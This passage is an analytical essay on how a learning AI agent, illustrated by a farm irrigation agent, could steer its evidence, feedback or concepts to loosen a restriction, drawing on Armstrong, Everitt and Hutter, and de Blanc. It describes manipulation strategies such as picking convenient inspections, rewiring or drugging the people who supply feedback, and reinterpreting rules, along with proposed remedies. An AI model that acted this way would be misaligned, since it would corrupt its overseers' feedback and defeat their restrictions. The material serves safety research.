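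*A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) analyses this kind of control in committees. The chair has no private information but can decide whether to continue the discussion or call a vote. Even if everyone hears the same evidence and knows what the chair wants, the chair gains by calling the vote when opinion has moved the way the chair wants and prolonging the debate when it has not. The members cannot correct for this by drawing inferences from the chair's decision to stop, because the chair has no hidden information for it to reveal. Similarly, the irrigation agent learns nothing further about what the designer meant from its own decision to stop asking.

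Salow also discusses a stopping rule that looks more troubling because it is certain to end. A coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and an inquirer tosses it until heads outnumber tails. This will eventually happen with either coin, but it doesn't guarantee evidence of bias. A sequence of 50 heads and 49 tails, for example, supports fairness because it is what a fair coin would typically produce.

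Suppose the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time and the inquirer starts with a credence of 0.5 in bias. If the first toss is heads, the inquirer stops with a credence of about 0.55, the highest possible under this rule. If heads first take the lead on the eleventh toss or later, the sequence favours fairness, and a first lead on toss 99 would leave the credence at 0.14. The inquirer has an 82% chance of stopping on a sequence that favours bias, with an average credence of about 0.54, and an 18% chance of stopping on one that favours fairness, with an average of about 0.32, so the overall average is 0.5.

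The rule is certain to end because it depends on the number of heads, not on the agent's credence. An agent that keeps experimenting until its credence reaches 0.6 may never stop. If it starts at 0.3, it has at least a 50% chance of never reaching 0.6, however many experiments it runs.

### Ten restrictions at once

The ceiling applies to each restriction separately, and an agent may have many. Suppose the farm gives its agent ten restrictions, each with a lax reading that has a credence of 0.05 and a permission threshold of 0.5, and that the readings are independent.

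If the agent learns the truth about all ten restrictions, the chance that at least one loosens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it instead runs the experiment most likely to loosen each restriction, each has a 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 chance of loosening, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The expected number of permissions doubles from 0.5 to 1, but half of these are expected to be wrongful, and the chance of at least one wrongful permission rises from zero to about 40%. The agent's expected credence in each lax reading is still 0.05.

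These figures depend on the lax readings being independent. Suppose instead the agent knows that the designer intended either one exception across the ten instructions or none, with a 50% chance of each. A combined inquiry could then always pick out one restriction, choosing the true exception if there is one and otherwise one of the ten at random. The agent would have a credence of 0.5 in the lax reading of that restriction, and would get permission there. At least one restriction would therefore be certain to loosen, compared with a 50% chance under full disclosure. A designer who examined the restrictions one at a time would miss this, because no single restriction would have more than a 10% chance of loosening. If the ten lax readings were either all correct or all incorrect, the chance of any loosening would be at most 10%.

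### Thresholds that leave less to gain

A higher threshold brings the ceiling p / t closer to p, the chance of permission under full disclosure. It also makes honest evidence less likely to be enough for permission. The table gives the irrigation agent's ceiling at four thresholds, then shows what happens if its only evidence comes from up to three operators, each right 80% of the time.

| Threshold | Highest chance of permission, any inquiry | Wrongful part | Three operators: permission if lax is correct | Three operators: permission if strict is correct |
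|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.99, the agent has almost nothing to gain from choosing its experiments, but three operators can never persuade it, so it would leave the well unused through the drought even if it was allowed to use it. A high threshold does much less harm when the agent can get conclusive evidence, as it can with the seven boxes. At a threshold of 0.9, six empty boxes bring its credence only to 0.75, so it has to open the seventh and learn the truth.

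A threshold set from the stakes alone is too low when the agent chooses the evidence. At the stakes used earlier (1 for the crop, 4 for a breach), pumping breaks even at a credence of 0.75. If the threshold is set there and the agent runs the experiment most likely to win permission, it pumps 40% of the time and breaks the restriction in a quarter of those cases. The gain of 0.4 and the loss of 0.1 × 4 cancel, so the designer, in the same position as the judge, does no better than by forbidding the well outright. Full disclosure would have been worth 0.3.

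The designer can also fix the length of the inquiry. If the agent must hear all three operators before the rule is applied to its credence, then with a threshold of 0.6 it gets permission with probability 0.34 instead of 0.44. Most of the reduction comes from wrongful permissions. If the lax reading is correct, the chance of permission falls only from 0.93 to 0.90, while if the strict reading is correct it falls from 0.23 to 0.10. The drawback is that the agent must keep asking after a first favourable answer while the crop dries out. The designer has to choose the length, because an agent that could choose it would stop after five boxes.

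A gradual rule could also replace the sharp threshold, letting the agent pump at a rate proportional to its credence. Its expected rate is then 30% of the maximum whatever it investigates. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains nothing from persuasion when the payoff is a concave function of the receiver's credence, which includes a linear function. But the agent would start pumping at 30% immediately, with a 70% chance that the water is forbidden. The expected wrongful pumping is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of the full amount, slightly more than with the five-box search.

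A rate that rises slowly at first and steeply near certainty avoids most of this. If the rate were the square of the credence, the agent would start at 9% of the full rate. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the sender when the payoff curves upwards in this way, so an agent that wanted to pump as much as possible would open all seven boxes. If it could not become certain, it would have to pump below the full rate, at 64% for a credence of 0.8.

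Charging the agent for its experiments can work against the designer. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extend their method to experiments whose cost is proportional to the uncertainty they are expected to remove. Opening all seven boxes removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and opening five removes about 0.40 bits on average. Opening all seven, which reveals the truth, would therefore cost the agent more than twice as much as opening five.

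Evidence that the agent does not control is more useful. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the chair's influence shrinks when the decision-maker can also gather evidence, and it disappears when that evidence is free. According to a news release on the published version from USC, the economists' university, competition between information sources also reduces the effect and sometimes removes it. The irrigation agent's designer could require an answer from the former assistant after all other inquiries, and apply the 0.6 threshold only after that answer. If the assistant's errors are independent of the letters, an agent that had opened five boxes would now get permission with probability 0.28, including a 0.04 probability of wrongful permission. Leaving the boxes shut and relying on the assistant would raise the probability of permission to 0.38, and no plan would raise it above about 0.39. But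 the assistant is wrong a fifth of the time, so an agent that relied on that answer alone would also leave the well unused in a fifth of the cases where it is allowed.

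## Restrictions learned from feedback that the agent can influence

So far, the irrigation agent could not change what the designer had meant. But an agent that learns its restriction from feedback may have no fixed meaning to discover. If the designer's marks determine the rule the agent will follow, and the agent can influence those marks, it can also influence which reading becomes correct.

Suppose the agent lays a hose from the well to the fields, and the designer inspects the farm before any pumping starts. A mark of "acceptable" makes the lax reading the agent's target, and "unacceptable" makes the strict reading its target. At noon the designer would notice the hose and mark it according to what the instruction meant, so the agent expects "acceptable" with probability 0.3. At dusk the designer would probably overlook the hose, so the agent expects "acceptable" with probability 0.9,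 whichever reading is correct.

An agent that treats the mark as evidence about what the designer meant would learn nothing from a dusk inspection, so its credence in the lax reading would stay at 0.3. An agent that adopts as its target whichever reading the mark indicates has a 90% chance of ending up with the lax reading if it arranges the inspection for dusk. If the saved crop is worth 1, this agent triples its expected payoff by doing so, from 0.3 to 0.9, without making any error in probability.

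### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on this problem for several years. His early blog post *Cake, or death!* describes an agent that gives equal credence to two utility functions, which are rules that assign a value to each outcome. One assigns a value of 1 to each cake the agent bakes for someone, and the other assigns 1 to each person it kills. The agent can produce either one cake or three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is correct. Asking loses it no utility, and the answer will leave it certain.

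The agent should choose the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(w | e, a) × Σ u(w) × P(C(u) | w)

Here *w* is a possible world, *e* is the evidence so far, *u* is a utility function, and C(u) is the claim that *u* is the correct one. The outer sum is over possible worlds, and the inner sum is over utility functions.

Armstrong begins with a faulty version of this rule, in which the agent judges its future actions by its current values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it currently values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will kill three people, which it currently values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, which is worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. The formula above corrects this by valuing each outcome according to what the agent will have learned in that world. Asking is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so the agent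 asks.

The correction fails if the agent works out in advance that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, with a value of 1, while not asking would still lead to three deaths, with a value of 1.5, because the agent's values change only when it hears the answer. The agent therefore kills three people without asking.

Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action predictably shift the learned values in any direction. For every action *a* and every utility function *u*,

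Expected P(C(u)) after a = P(C(u))

The agent may still ask questions, but if it already knows that the programmer would say "cake", it must already value cake.

This has the same form as conservation of expected evidence, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls it conservation of expected ethics. He uses "motivated value selection" for cases where an agent's current values lead it to manipulate how it learns new ones. An agent that learns from answers could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous wording, or present hypothetical cases known to draw the response it wanted. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

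### Being told and knowing what one would be told

Some readers doubted that a Bayesian agent would have this problem. One commented on the original post that an agent that knows the programmer will say "cake" can already conclude that it is in the world where cake is correct. But Armstrong's worlds contain only what actually happens, so a world in which the agent never asks contains no answer. The reader accepted this, but pointed out that the problem seems to disappear if each world also specifies what would happen under every strategy the agent might choose.

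The same dispute came up again in the comments on Armstrong's 2014 post *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*. A commenter argued that updating on evidence about values still means forming beliefs, so conservation of expected evidence should apply. Learning that an action has a low value is bad news, but a Bayesian agent would not wish it had silenced whoever delivered it.

Armstrong answered that the agents he had in mind do not follow a single utility function throughout. Their values change as they receive information, and the designer has to build in any conservation law that governs those changes. To show that "being told is not the same as knowing we would be told," he gave the example of a child who thinks that taking a cookie will become wrong if his mother says so. The child knows she would say so but doesn't consider it wrong until she does, so he takes the cookie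 without asking. Armstrong agreed that this is a stupid way to reason, though he thought many children and adults do it.

Another commenter replied that an expected answer is already evidence. If the agent predicts with high confidence that its programmer will call an action bad, it should already conclude that it should not take that action.

The commenters are right about an agent that treats the mother's word as evidence of an independent fact, because the theorem applies to that agent and the agent gains nothing by avoiding the question. But Armstrong's argument holds for an agent whose update rule makes the cookie wrong only once the mother has spoken. The theorem does not determine which of these agents a designer has built. An irrigation agent could assign coherent probabilities to every possible mark even if the mark itself sets the agent's target.

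### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

Armstrong soon found that his condition allowed too much. In a variant from the 2015 paper, the agent can make three of one product or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. It gives credence 0.5 to a utility function that values cake and 0.5 to one that values death, so it expects to make three of the easier product, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source then tells it that the correct values favour the harder product. The agent's credence in each utility function is still 0.5, but it now expects to make only one of the product it values, for a value of 1.

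If the agent's values respond only to what it is told, it would do better to avoid hearing this, although hearing it changes neither average. Armstrong therefore proposed a stronger condition that must hold given any fact *h*, such as "cake is hard to make":

Expected P(C(u) | h) after a = P(C(u) | h)

He admitted that he did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this condition, and that it might be too strong to be useful unless designers limit the facts it covers.

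Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, returns to the simpler condition and lists five things that an agent might do if it learns its values from people's answers:

- not ask
- ask casually
- ask emphatically
- build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other
- build a robot that works out what people are going to answer, then rewires them to give the opposite answer

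If the two answers are equally likely at the start, all five leave the expected credence in each utility function unchanged. Ryan Carey noted in a comment on the post that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same condition, under the name Weak Desire Reflection.

For the irrigation agent, reversing every answer would raise the expected weight on the lax reading from 0.3 to 0.7, so the simple condition would rule that out. But the agent could satisfy the condition by changing answers more selectively. Suppose it makes the designer say "strict" whenever the true answer would have been "lax", and "lax" in 3/7 of the cases where the true answer would have been "strict". The chance of hearing "lax" is still 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. The agent then gets permission to use the well 30% of the time, always in cases where the designer meant to forbid it.

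With a threshold of 0.6 and honest evidence, at most 40% of permissions could be wrongful. That limit does not apply here because the agent has replaced the designer's answer with one it controls, keeping the overall frequencies the same, and is no longer estimating what the designer meant. Armstrong's stronger condition would rule out both robots on his list, because rewiring changes the probability of each answer given what people would have said if left alone.

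### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines these ideas precisely. In its framework, an agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The complete sequence of actions and observations is the agent's history, *h*. A reward function *R* assigns a score to each complete history, and a learning process *ρ* specifies how probable each reward function is after that history, written P(R | h, ρ). This definition of a learning process is broad enough to cover an agent that writes down its own reward function.

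The agent chooses its actions with a policy, *π*. The environment, *μ*, determines how likely each observation is after each action. The agent is uncertain about the environment, and its prior, *ξ*, gives its initial credence in each possible environment.

To define riggability, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. At any point in the interaction, with partial history g, the agent can calculate what this average will be if it follows a given policy for the rest of the time:

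Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) × e(h)

The learning process is unriggable if this sum is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far, and riggable otherwise. Under an unriggable process, the average reward function is a martingale.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment. More exactly, there must be a rule, *η*, that assigns probabilities to the reward functions in each environment, such that

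P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent uses its history to update its credences about the environment, then works out what those credences imply about its reward. Its actions can affect how much it learns but not the fact it is learning about. Every such process is therefore unriggable, for the same reason that a Bayesian agent cannot expect to become more confident in a fixed claim.

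The researchers illustrate the definitions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| Child's belief about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
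|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue and follows the answer. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns a fact that was already settled, whichever parent they ask. But if the parents are certain to disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

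When the answers are independent, the average does not depend on whom the child asks, but the outcome still can. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the process were uninfluenceable, this environment would fix a single probability for the banking reward. That probability would have to be 1, because a child who asked the mother would become certain of banking, and also 0, because a child who asked the father would become certain of medicine. The process is therefore influenceable.

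Careful checking can make a learning process easier to manipulate. Armstrong's introduction to the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, describes an agent facing two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the agent immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, the process is uninfluenceable, even though the guard may be lying.

Suppose instead that the agent must be 99% sure which guard is truthful before it asks that guard and adopts the answer. An agent that is 98% sure, and expects an answer it doesn't want, can stop investigating. If it is powerful enough, it can force the truthful guard to give a different answer before the investigation is finished. Similarly, if the designer's mark counted only once the irrigation agent was sure that a proper inspection had taken place, the agent could decide when to become sure.

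### Losing at chess, and giving up reward with certainty

An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to manipulate it. In another example from the 2020 paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Normally it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to invert the reward so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. Either way, the probability that it will be rewarded for a white victory is 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts its reward and loses.

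The average stays the same because it does not depend on which reward goes with which side. The change would violate Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015. If the coin gives the agent white, inverting the reward changes the probability that the agent wants white to win from 1 to 0.

The researchers' Theorem 4 states that an unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. For any process *ρ* that is unriggable under a prior *ξ*, there is another process *ρ′* and a prior *ξ′*, possibly over a larger set of environments, such that:

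- P(o | g, a, ξ) = P(o | g, a, ξ′), so the two priors predict the same observation *o* after any partial history *g* and action *a*
- Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R = Σ P(R | h, ρ′) × R, so the two processes have the same average reward function after every complete history
- *ρ′* is uninfluenceable under *ξ′*

The equivalence may require unusual reward functions. When the parents' answers are independent, the child's process becomes uninfluenceable if the reward is 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medical reward in the environment where both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the banking and medical rewards where they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to be someone who would give either answer, so the average of the two possible rewards is exactly the banking reward.

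The two processes have the same averages, so they also have the same optimal behaviour, and the chess agent can still lose deliberately. The theorem shows that we could describe this behaviour as learning about an environment if we allow strange enough environments and reward functions.

Riggable processes can lead to a more obvious failure. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the process might select. The researchers prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this when it acts optimally. Theorem 7 gives a converse for riggable processes:

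ρ is riggable ⇔ for some σ, the optimal policy for σ∘ρ sacrifices reward with certainty

Here *σ* is an affine relabelling, which replaces the reward functions with others while preserving weighted averages, and *σ∘ρ* is the learning process after that replacement. The theorem implies that every riggable process would cause this behaviour under some relabelling of its rewards, but not necessarily with its original ones.

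For example, suppose the designer will allow use of the well if one of the fields has wilted by the time of the inspection, and forbid it otherwise. The agent can stop watering that field, which lowers its score by 0.2. It then adopts the lax reading, pumps from the well and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The agent therefore lets the field wilt, because if it kept the field healthy, it would adopt the strict reading, leave the well alone and score 0.

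If the agent kept the field healthy and pumped anyway, it would score 1 instead of 0.8 under the lax reading. Under the strict reading, where breaking the restriction lowers the score by 4, it would score −3 instead of −3.2. The agent has given up 0.2 under both readings to influence which one it learns.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a simulated grid of 12 squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting position and the mother is two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The agent learns a career from the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives the two careers equal weight. A banker scores 10 for reaching the money, a doctor scores 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1.

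The researchers compared a standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose correct career is whatever the mother would say if the agent went to ask her. They trained both by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action through repeated trials, and ran it 1,000 times for each set-up. They evaluated the standard agent against the counterfactual agent's target, which they treated as correct.

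| Prior belief about the parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own target | Standard agent, by the correct target | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

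In the first case, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, but the standard agent visits her first, because it cannot become a banker until it hears the answer. The detour takes four extra moves and reduces its score from 9.9 to 9.5. Going straight to the money would have been better under either reward function, so the standard agent is sacrificing reward with certainty.

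When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent behaves like the child with the cookie. It avoids both parents and takes the money. This scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by the agent's own target, but the true score is −0.1 because the money is worth nothing to a doctor.

When the answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It scores 5.2 by its own target but only 2.45 by the mother's answers, since the parents disagree half the time. The lower score depends on the choice to treat the mother as the authority. The case in which both parents say "doctor" is stronger evidence of a fault, because the agent avoids an answer that both parents give.

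The scores can be worked out by hand from the rules of the grid. The experiment confirms that a simple learning algorithm finds these policies, but it provides no evidence about how often larger systems would do so.

### Asking what the feedback would have been

Armstrong and colleagues propose to fix this by making the agent's target depend on what the feedback would have been under some default policy. They compare three instructions about a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote an hour ago cannot change it. An agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own. But if the agent is told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had the agent never been turned on, writing a new one does not help.

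Any learning process *ρ* can be converted in this way. The designer chooses a default policy, *π*, and in each environment averages over the histories that the policy would produce:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The result depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does, so the converted process is uninfluenceable. For example, the irrigation agent's target could be the mark the designer would have given at a noon inspection. The agent would then learn nothing about its target from a dusk inspection, and its expected credence in the lax reading would stay at 0.3.

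The remedy makes it harder for the designer to change the restriction later. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer must decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking". If the designer reconsidered the well in August, the new mark would affect the agent only as evidence about what the noon mark would have been. The researchers leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

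They also describe an algebraic method that makes a process unriggable by adjusting the reward function after each action to cancel any predictable shift. But the adjusted reward can be one the original process would never have selected, such as 1.5 times one reward minus 0.5 times another.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* thought this mathematical approach was "most likely a dead end". His counterexample is an agent that is certain from the start that its reward depends on how much its human teacher smiles. The learning process is unriggable because nothing the agent does can change that reward function, but the agent still has a strong reason to drug the teacher.

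The example shows that protecting the learning process does not make the target safe. If its fixed target were a season without complaints, the irrigation agent could hide the hose from the designer without changing that target. The commenter wanted extra constraints to separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. He also warned that an agent might behave unsafely or inefficiently if it started with a prior that ruled out influencing the reward when it clearly could.

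Armstrong had proposed a different remedy in 2015, which was to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When an agent switches from utility function *u* to utility function *v*, the designer adds constants so that it now maximises

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

The arrows show whether the switch happens (u→v) or fails (u→u), and E is the expected value. The constants replace the utility that the agent expects under *v* with the utility it would have expected under *u*. If switching from the strict reading to the lax one would let the irrigation agent gain 1 from the well, the adjustment subtracts 1, so the agent has no reason to arrange a dusk inspection.

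But the agent has no reason to prefer a noon inspection either. Armstrong recognised that an indifferent agent might fail to preserve the mechanism that updates its values, or might build other agents without that mechanism. Such an agent would also give up anything it might value after the switch for a tiny gain beforehand.

### Restricting actions instead of changing the target

Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Armstrong for the conservation principle but applies it to the agent's choice of actions. Wireheading means tampering with a reward signal instead of doing the task it was meant to reward. Researchers studying wireheading still cite Everitt and Hutter's proposal, including in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which considers rewards that are bounded and homeostatic (dependent on keeping some quantity near a set level).

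Everitt and Hutter's agent uses its rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. It makes two predictions about the reward *r* in each state of the world, *s*. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe that reward, allowing for any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function assigns that value to the state. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions match for every reward in every state the action might lead to:

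B(r | s) = C(r | s)

For the irrigation agent, a noon inspection passes this test because the probability of seeing "acceptable" and the probability that the arrangement really is acceptable are both 0.3. For a dusk inspection, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the agent is not allowed to arrange one. The designer does not have to list possible tricks in advance, as long as the agent can predict their effect on the marks.

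Everitt and Hutter prove that every permitted action preserves the agent's average credence in each utility function:

Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = C(u)

Before acting, the agent therefore cannot gain by steering what it will learn. The value of an action reduces to Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), which depends on the states the action may lead to and on the agent's present credences about utility. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

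They illustrate the restriction with a chess agent that assigns credence 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. Both score a neutral position as 0. Without the restriction, the agent loses deliberately and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second utility function fits that report, so the agent becomes certain of it and expects a value of 1. With the restriction, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

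They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, some of which had faulty reward sensors. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises its observed reward, always chose a state where the sensor reported the highest possible reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors. The test usually also excluded sensors that reversed the reward, because the agent did not consider all the utility functions equally likely. If two opposite utility functions were equally likely, a reversed sensor could pass, just as reversing people's answers can preserve the average in Armstrong's list.

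The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one action passes the test and that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working properly. Everitt and Hutter left open how to construct such predictions in general and how much a small mismatch would matter. They also noted that the restriction does not prevent accidental tampering or tampering by someone else. Whether the restriction works depends on what the agent can foresee. If the irrigation agent wrongly expected the designer to notice the hose at dusk, both predictions would be 0.3 and the inspection would pass the test.

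## Choosing new concepts in which to state an old restriction

So far, only the irrigation agent's evidence or feedback has changed, while its concept of a river has stayed the same. But an agent that keeps learning may also replace the concepts it uses to describe the world. Suppose the farm upgrades its agent over the winter. The old agent sorted water into river water and other water. The new agent models water as a continuous flow, in which rain soaks into the hills, seeps through gravel, runs along the channel for a while and sinks back into the ground. Nothing in this model marks where the river begins, but the new agent still has to obey the instruction "take no water from the river".

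To do so, it needs a translation, a rule that says which situations in the new model fall under a concept of the old one. Three are open to it:

| Translation | What counts as river water | Probability that pumping breaks the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Water in the channel | 0.1 |
| 30-day | Water that would reach the channel within 30 days | 0.6 |
| Catchment | All water in the valley that drains into the channel | 1.0 |

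The probabilities reflect what the successor believes about the ground beneath the well. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the pump would pull water out of the channel through the bank, a 50% chance that the well holds groundwater less than 30 days' travel from the channel, and a 40% chance that the groundwater is slower than that. In all three cases, the water fell as rain somewhere in the catchment.

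### Why the claim has to stay the same

Under each translation, the successor's credences obey the theorem. Suppose it adopts the 30-day translation and puts dye in the well to see whether any reaches the channel within 30 days. If the test is right 80% of the time, a positive result has probability 0.56 and raises the chance of a breach from 0.6 to about 0.86. A negative result has probability 0.44 and lowers it to about 0.27. The weighted average is still 0.6. Under the channel translation, the average would also stay at 0.1, and under the catchment translation, the chance of a breach would stay at 1 whatever the test showed.

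But the old agent put the probability of a breach at 0.7. A successor that adopts the channel translation puts it at 0.1 without learning anything new about the designer or the well. Its credence that it is allowed to pump rises from 0.3 to 0.9, which meets a permission threshold of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. Evidence would have to multiply the odds by 21 to produce the same change, and an agent starting at 0.3 has at most a one in three chance of finding evidence that takes it to 0.9.

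The proof of the theorem shows where the protection lapses. It equates the average of P(L | Eᵢ) with P(L), and the same claim L appears on both sides. If the agent replaces L with a new claim L′ along the way, the later credences average to P(L′):

Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(L′ | Eᵢ) = P(L′)

Let L be the claim that the designer's instruction allows use of the well, and L′ the claim that pumping would take no water from the channel. These are different claims, and the agent may coherently give L a credence of 0.3 and L′ a credence of 0.9 at the same time. If there is an error, it is in treating L′ as the new wording of L. Yudkowsky's statement of the theorem covered only a fixed proposition, so the example does not contradict it.

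### De Blanc's procedure for mapping new states to old ones

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the general problem. An agent's ontology is the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If a programmer states the agent's goal in one ontology and the agent then adopts another, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, where the programmer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. After the agent adopts a model based on quantum physics, that model may contain no atoms.

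De Blanc proposes building a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, the agent can evaluate a new state by mapping it back and applying U. The map can be uncertain, so that a single new state corresponds to several old ones with different probabilities. The goal could also be defined through the agent's sensor readings, which remain the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because programmers care about the world outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

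De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action *x*, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and the agent makes an observation that depends on that state. Let Tˣ stand for the transition probabilities and A for the observation probabilities, with a subscript of 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. He also defines a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other:

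- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of the action there and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly.
- A₀φ should be close to A₁, so that both models predict similar observations.
- The same should hold with the two models exchanged.

He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when one probability distribution is a worse approximation of another, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

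His test case is an agent that believes its corridor has four squares. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second square to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It divided the middle square about equally between the old second and third. The agent's goal therefore became the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

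A restriction on the inner squares would translate less neatly under the same map. If the programmer had forbidden the old third square, the new fourth square would be fully forbidden and the new middle square about half forbidden, so the restriction would no longer have a sharp boundary.

The map depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the value of the crop, so a successor that had to use the best-scoring map could not pick the channel translation in order to save the crop. But the program found several local optima, maps that no small change improves though a better one may exist. A successor that could decide when to stop searching might stop at one that suited it.

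De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, such as the successor's model of flowing water. Structure may also be the wrong guide to what a designer meant. Suppose the designer wrote the instruction in order to respect a neighbour's right to the water. If that right doesn't affect the agent's observations or what its actions do, it won't affect the map either.

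He also suggests that the programmer could list a family of possible models and have the procedure translate the goal into each one before anyone switches the agent on. That would take the choice away from the successor, if its eventual model is on the list.

### Giving each translation a weight

Another answer to the river example is that the successor should not have adopted any one translation outright. It does not know which of them matches what the designer meant, so it can give each a credence, as the old agent did with the strict and lax readings. Suppose it gives the channel translation 0.2, the 30-day translation 0.3 and the catchment translation 0.5. The probability that pumping breaks the restriction is then

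0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.70

Changing the model has not changed the answer. The successor now has a credence in the claim that the channel translation is the right one, so the theorem applies to that claim. Suppose the successor asks the designer's former assistant, who is right 80% of the time, whether the designer meant only the water in the channel. A "yes" has probability 0.32 and would raise the weight on the channel translation from 0.2 to 0.5, lowering the chance of a breach to 0.475. A "no" has probability 0.68 and would raise the chance of a breach to about 0.81. The probability-weighted average is 0.7, the same as the chance of a breach before the successor asks.

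By this standard, a successor that adopts the channel translation outright raises a credence from 0.2 to 1 without evidence. That is the same mistake as becoming more confident in the lax reading because the crop is failing.

This reply depends on a requirement beyond the theorem, that the successor's starting weights reproduce the old agent's 0.7 chance of a breach. Without it, a successor could start with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which put the chance at 0.34. Its credences would be coherent throughout, and it would expect any later inquiry to leave that figure at 0.34 on average.

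Even that requirement leaves the successor a good deal of freedom, because many sets of weights average to 0.7. They differ in how they respond to evidence. Suppose the successor can find out for certain whether the well water would reach the channel within 30 days, and treats the geology as unrelated to what the designer meant:

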